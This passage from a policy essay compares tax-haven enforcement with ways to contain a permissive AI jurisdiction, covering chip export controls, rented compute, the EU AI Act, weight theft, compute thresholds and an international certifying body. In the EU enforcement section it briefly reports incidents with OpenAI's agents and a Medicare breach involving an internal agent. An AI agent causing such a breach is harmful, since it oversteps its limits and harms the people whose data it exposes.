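| FATF lists | Experts' review of laws and results | Banks and businesses in the listed country | Foreign banks make payments slower or refuse them |
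| Minimum tax | Each group's profits and taxes by country | The multinational | Another country collects the missing tax |

In three of the four rows, a haven can't block the penalty. An American payer withholds the FATCA tax, a bank in London closes an account, and France bills a French company. The CRS is the exception, because the haven's officials have to punish its own banks. That may help explain why close to 30 percent of the Danish accounts went unreported, though some banks probably just had an old address for the customer.

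A second source of data also helps tax offices detect missing reports. The Danish researchers could tell that reports were missing only because they had separate data on bank transfers. A tax office with only the haven's reports can't tell whether a bank that reports no Danish customers really has none or is hiding them.

### The United States stays out

Only a country with a large market can impose a penalty that works without a haven's consent, and such a country can also exempt itself. The United States, for example, has never joined the CRS. It receives detailed information under FATCA and sends much less back. Godar and Vergara note that American banks don't have to identify or report the people behind accounts held by companies. Some deposits seem to have moved from havens to the United States after the CRS began.

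Latin America has the most to lose from this, because its residents keep an estimated 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States. Formally, exchange agreements cover 76 percent of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but the share covered falls to 44 percent if wealth in the United States in fact stays mostly hidden. Many poor countries are also outside the CRS, but usually because they can't afford the systems needed to send information in return. No exchange covers about 37 percent of sub-Saharan Africans' offshore wealth.

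The United States got similar treatment on the minimum tax. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair to American companies. It dropped the proposal in June, after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from parts of the minimum tax. In January 2026 the wider group of countries negotiating through the OECD accepted this exemption, called the "side-by-side" arrangement. Other countries can no longer collect a top-up from a group with an American parent under either the main rule or the backstop, but a haven can still charge such a group 15 percent itself.

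The justification is that the United States has its own minimum tax on companies' foreign profits. But that tax applies to a company's combined foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can make up for low taxes in another. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in France, taxed at 25 percent, and $100 million, untaxed, in a haven. The American tax is about 12.6 percent of the $200 million, or $25.2 million. The group can subtract 90 percent of its French tax, or $22.5 million, leaving $2.7 million to pay. A German rival with the same paper profits in the haven would owe a top-up of $15 million.

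For American groups, then, the 15 percent tax again depends on the haven's consent. If the haven charges it, the group pays $15 million there. If the haven charges nothing, the group saves $12.3 million and has a good reason to stay. Havens with many European customers will probably keep the tax, because otherwise European governments would collect the money. A haven that depends mainly on American companies has more reason to undercut the 15 percent rate. Alstadsæter and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of global profit shifting to American multinationals. The governments involved plan to review the arrangement by 2029.

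## Could the same controls contain a permissive AI jurisdiction?

The American tax on uncooperative banks worked because nearly every large bank needs American investments. Similarly, nearly every large AI developer needs advanced chips, and the United States has a good deal of control over who can buy them. In principle, it could cut off the supply to a country whose AI rules endanger others. But a permissive jurisdiction can also affect other countries through the computing power it rents out, the services it sells and the model weights that leave it as files.

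| Channel | Is there a gate? | Can anyone see the use? | Whom can a government penalise? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes, at the factory and the border | The building is visible, but not the work inside it | The seller, the buyer and the data centre | A seller can refuse new chips, but the old ones keep working |
| Rented computing | Yes, when the customer signs up | The provider can see who the customer is and how much they use | The provider | The provider can cut off access, but the customer keeps any model already trained |
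| Services sold abroad | Yes, at the developer's servers | The developer can keep records | A developer that wants customers in that market | The developer can withdraw the service, but not the harm it has done |
| Stolen weights | Only the developer's own security | No | The thief, if anyone finds them, or a careless developer | No |
| Published weights | Only before publication | No | The publisher | No |

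The supply in the first three rows depends on a company with something to lose, but in the last two, control ends as soon as someone else has the file.

### Chips and data centres

Computing power, or "compute", is the part of AI development that governments can police most easily. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Training needs large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. And regulators can count operations, which gives them a number to write into law. Trager and colleagues add that a chip, unlike an algorithm, can be in only one owner's possession at a time.

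The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally repeal it until November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear in the meantime which older guidance still applied.

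On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed that selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries requires a licence, wherever they are. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the subsidiaries may have been able to buy chips without a licence for 18 months, though Trump officials disagreed about whether this loophole had ever existed.

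The current rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the licence requirement to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It also warns that a country which tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system. Such a penalty would apply to the whole country, like a place on the money-laundering lists, and the country couldn't block it.

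But the United States penalises countries for letting chips reach its rivals, not for having dangerous AI rules. The licence requirement for the five countries also exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as long as someone reports the shipments. An American developer could therefore equip a data centre in any of the five without this licence, however loose the local AI safety rules were. Washington could decide to use the same tool to punish lax safety rules.

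Restricted chips also get past the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was more cautious, saying in late November that controls would tighten if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

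Even a leaky control can slow developers. Tao, writing for a Chinese state newspaper, relays a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips could help widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. He also quotes Chinese analysts who expect more companies to switch to Chinese chips. This effect is plausible, though the newspaper has an obvious reason to stress it. A buyer who finds another supplier no longer fears losing the first one, just as the shadow fleet's operators stopped fearing European port inspectors.

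### Checking where a chip is

Export officials approve a chip's destination when the seller ships it, and usually have to trust the buyer after that. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check whether chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as possible methods.

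The signals can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip's distance from the server, *d*, can be no more than

d ≤ (300,000 km/s × t) / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may just be busy, so somebody would have to investigate.

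In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

The version that a House committee passed in March is fairly loose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that it would require only one type of check, chosen by the Commerce Department. If the department chose inspections, they would only have to be "periodic", so a data centre might know when to expect them. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the concern about predictable inspections is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits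 for the same reason. In early December, Congress was still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

A location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A customer in another country can use a chip that never leaves Singapore.

### Renting computing power

The November rule is mainly meant to close that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is now the American government's official term for AI.) A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran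 and Russia.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, that many would take nearly four years to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run or adapt a model, but not enough to train a large one in a reasonable time.

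The limit applies jointly to linked data centres that work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among its own sites. It also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit must get a licence or stop by 17 February 2027, or they risk losing access to future chips. The rule doesn't cover the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

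Cloud companies already have much of the information needed to enforce such a rule. They record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the researchers tested it on customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well it works on those who are. A customer can also spread work over several providers that don't compare records.

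Providers seem to be taking the rule seriously. According to SemiAnalysis, companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business in the first two and a half weeks, though some of it may resume with licences. The firm also thinks that Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run them in foreign data centres. But enforcement can be slow. In 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that bought many Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

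This may be the most promising control for AI safety as well. A regulator could require every large provider to ask what a customer is training and under which country's rules, and to refuse service if the answer is unsatisfactory. The check has to come before training, because a customer refused later would keep any model it had already finished.

### Selling services abroad

The EU's AI Act is a market-access rule, so it binds anyone who sells into the EU, wherever they made the product. A developer in San Francisco or Shenzhen that offers a general-purpose model there has the same duties as one in Paris. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

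Losing the market would often cost a developer more than the fine. Suppose a developer has revenue of €20 billion a year, a fifth of it from Europe. The largest possible fine would be €600 million, but exclusion would cost €4 billion in sales every year. A developer with no European customers or assets has little reason to fear either.

So far, the reported enforcement consists of questions and warnings. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August. On 11 September, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or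 even recall AI models". A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) still described these events as the first test of the rules.

The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to check companies with far larger technical teams, and will rely on those companies for much of their information. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is poorly suited to an accident like the Medicare breach, which involved an internal agent. The Commission can still pressure OpenAI because the company wants to sell its other models in Europe, but it would have much less influence over a laboratory that sold nothing there.

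A recall works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can do little more than order European companies to stop offering the model.

### When the weights get out

Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that determined governments, and possibly others, could steal AI models. Preventing theft depends largely on security at the developer and its data centres. One precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. Copying the largest Llama 3.1 model would take eleven minutes at ten gigabits per second, but seven and a half days at ten megabits per second. The slower speed would give guards more time to notice the theft. The limit would be awkward for a popular service, because its answers to users also have to leave the servers.

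A country that wants to keep AI risks inside its borders therefore needs strict security rules even if it is permissive about everything else. The November rule does not address this need. When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, it removed the model-weight export category, which had never taken practical effect.

When a developer publishes weights on purpose, the only control is its decision to publish. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. So if American and European rules kept a dangerous ability from the public, but Chinese developers kept publishing, anyone could download a model with that ability some months later. Running one is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about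 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

A perimeter around the closed models thus gives people time to prepare, and its value depends on how they use it. Eight months (an invented figure) would be long enough to repair many of the security holes that a new model can find, but far too short to build up vaccine stockpiles against an engineered disease. For dangers of that kind, the perimeter has to include every country whose developers can train such a model and might publish it. There are still few of these countries, so an agreement is conceivable, but their number will grow as costs fall.

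### Why compute thresholds age

How quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date depends on how fast developers learn to do more with less. Suppose that a given ability takes C₀ operations to train today, and that developers become *g* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, the same ability takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate *g* at about six. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The two-year figure is below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

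California's threshold of 10^26 training operations would already miss some of the world's most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders might not realise that a model falls below the threshold.

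A compute threshold can also cover too many models. Ansari notes that the training compute of frontier models had been doubling about every six months, so a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models soon covers many routine ones. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 for that reason. This would spare routine models the paperwork, but it would also exempt efficient models that may be just as capable as those still covered. No single threshold solves both problems, because training compute has become a less reliable measure of capability.

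Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, avoid the problem by defining frontier AI by what it can do. This makes sense, but a regulator then has to test the model, and for many dangers it can do so only after training has produced the weights. A sensible compromise would be to use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must notify the regulator, and capability tests to decide which models need strict rules.

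Chips remain important even as thresholds become outdated. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country with few chips can run fewer experiments, even if each finished model needs less compute than before.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues combined several of these controls into one proposal in 2023. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum safety standards. It would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting those standards, based on both what the law requires and whether officials enforce it. Members would then use trade to pressure non-members.

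The organisation could require each country to license three things:

- **Large models**, for example those above 10^24 operations. The developer would describe the training beforehand, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the model's risks.
- **The companies that train them**, which would have to show that their security is good and that they have followed the rules before.
- **Large data centres**, for example those with more than 1,000 suitable chips. They would account for their chips, refuse unlicensed customers, and report customers who train frontier models.

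Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included any AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. A country that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose the penalties itself.

A country might have to write these trade bans into its own law to be certified. Normally, a government that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade, so each government would rather leave the punishment to others. With the bans already in law, they would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them.

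A simple example with invented numbers shows the advantage and the price. Suppose a country trades AI goods equally with ten others, each worth 1 to it, and strict rules would cost it 2. If *m* of the ten are members, joining keeps its trade with them but ends its trade with the other 10 − m. Staying out does the reverse. The country joins when

m − (10 − m) > 2

so *m* has to be at least seven. If members could choose whether to apply the bans, the country could join without giving up any trade, and would do so when the trade it stood to lose by staying out was worth more than 2. Three members would be enough if all of them applied the bans, but nine would be needed if only a quarter did.

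Compulsory bans therefore make a large group stable but a small group hard to start. They can also fail suddenly. In a group of eight, each member has seven partners inside the group. If one leaves, the rest have six and no longer gain by staying. Trager and colleagues concede that the compulsory version needs more political will at the start, and that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave. They would let a small group begin and expand later. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that "just a few major players" might be enough. That is plausible if the few include the largest markets, since real countries aren't equal as they are in the example.

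Civil aviation shows how such controls could work. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how governments oversee their airlines. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold.

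Better aircraft must explain much of that. Airlines also lose customers when their planes crash, and investigators can learn from each wreck. Neither is true of a rare AI disaster that mostly hurts outsiders. Trager and colleagues also cite the money-laundering reviews, which found that 76 percent of countries complied in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. But a country can comply on paper while the crime continues, as Cambodia's scam compounds showed.

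### Armies and great powers

The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, because private companies do most of the frontier work, and think military agreements will take longer. They hope civilian rules will give governments practice with inspection methods they could later use for weapons. The exclusion probably makes the proposal more acceptable, but a government could avoid the rules by taking over a civilian project and calling it military, using the same chips and much the same model. The AI Act also excludes military systems, and Qiao and colleagues leave them out of their review.

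Great powers are a bigger difficulty, because the United States or China could undermine the system by staying out. Members would lose much of their power to withhold chips without the United States, and if China stayed out, it would remain a steady source of open-weight models, which no import ban can stop people from downloading. Both countries also have home markets large enough that they could bear being excluded. The United States has already stayed out of the bank-reporting standard and won an exemption from the minimum tax, so it might well expect another exemption here.

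Trager and colleagues admit that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. They also think the great powers share an interest in keeping small groups from getting dangerous abilities from published models. That interest may grow as models improve, but for now Chinese companies keep publishing theirs.

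### Capture, trade law and proof

The people who know enough to write the standards mostly work for the companies that would have to follow them. Those companies could press for rules that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford. To limit industry's influence, Trager and colleagues suggest as a model the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certifier whose assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes. They would also give seats to outside experts and to countries without frontier developers. This would help, but a board member who can't judge a technical standard may still have to rely on someone from the industry.

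Governments might also misuse the organisation, by using inspections to learn a rival's secrets or by refusing a certificate to a country they dislike for other reasons. To protect secrets, each government would inspect its own companies, and the organisation would examine only the government. The organisation could also take confidential briefings, as the IAEA does with intelligence. But the more a country keeps from the organisation, the more its certificate depends on trust.

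Trade law allows restrictions that protect life, health or national security, unless they are disguised protectionism. A ban may also have to pass a "necessity test", which weighs how important its goal is, how much it contributes to that goal, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think their bans would probably pass if they were effective and followed an international standard.

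That seems right for a chatbot or a self-driving car, but less so for ordinary goods with AI somewhere in their supply chain. Suppose a furniture company writes its emails with an uncertified chatbot. Banning its chairs would do almost nothing for safety, and banning the chatbot would be milder. A customs officer also can't tell from a chair which software the company used. The ban would be easier to defend and enforce if it covered only AI services and products that contain AI.

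Verification is the weakest part of these controls. In 2023, Trager and colleagues assumed that regulators could check whether a developer had trained a model on the chips it named. In 2026, Ansari examined 20 hardware methods for monitoring AI and found that the ones an international treaty needs most are the least developed. Governments in the EU, the United States and Britain still depend on developers to report their own compute.

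One method would build a meter into each chip. A published design uses up to 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100, so the chip has room for them. But nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the meter. Counting from April 2026, enough chips would have it between late 2031 and 2034. Chips already have counters that record operations, but chipmakers designed these to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

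Ansari argues that the meter needn't be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector would find. This is a more realistic goal, and nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way, but it requires someone to inspect the meter in person.

Governments aren't ready to supply the other evidence a certifier would need. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found most of them weak on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. Most countries would fail a serious certification standard today, and a certificate based on a standard low enough for them to pass would mean little.

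### Inspectors or mutual recognition

OpenAI's leaders and others have proposed an international agency like the IAEA, with its own inspectors. A looser alternative is mutual recognition, in which friendly countries accept each other's approvals without a central organisation. China, for example, recognises foreign pilots' licences if the issuing country met ICAO's minimum standards.

| | Certifying jurisdictions | International inspectors | Mutual recognition |
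|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer? | Its own government, or the organisation on request | The agency | Its own government |
| Who checks the government? | The organisation | The agency | Other governments, if they choose to |
| What happens after a breach? | Members restrict trade | The agency refers it to the UN Security Council | Partners stop accepting the country's approvals |
| What is the main weakness? | Countries may comply only on paper | A great power can veto action | Companies can look for the most lenient member |

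Inspectors from an international agency would provide the strongest evidence, because they wouldn't have to rely on a government's account of its own companies. Trager and colleagues object that inspectors might carry secrets from one country to another, and that the Security Council is slow and political. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, where most of the risk from frontier models now arises.

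Mutual recognition is the quickest to set up, since a few governments that trust each other can start without the rest. It works best for local harms, where a bad approval hurts the users of one product. For dangers that affect everyone, it has the same flaw as the EU's sandboxes, because a company can go to the most lenient authority and then operate everywhere. Outsiders also have little reason to respect standards they didn't help write.

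Trager and colleagues think the approaches can coexist, with a global minimum and stricter rules among allies. Inspection could be part of such a mix if it were limited to the largest data centres, which are few and hard to hide. Inspectors there could count chips and check seals without seeing the model. This would reveal much less than a full inspection, but it would let the United States and China check some of each other's claims years before chips with reliable meters are common.
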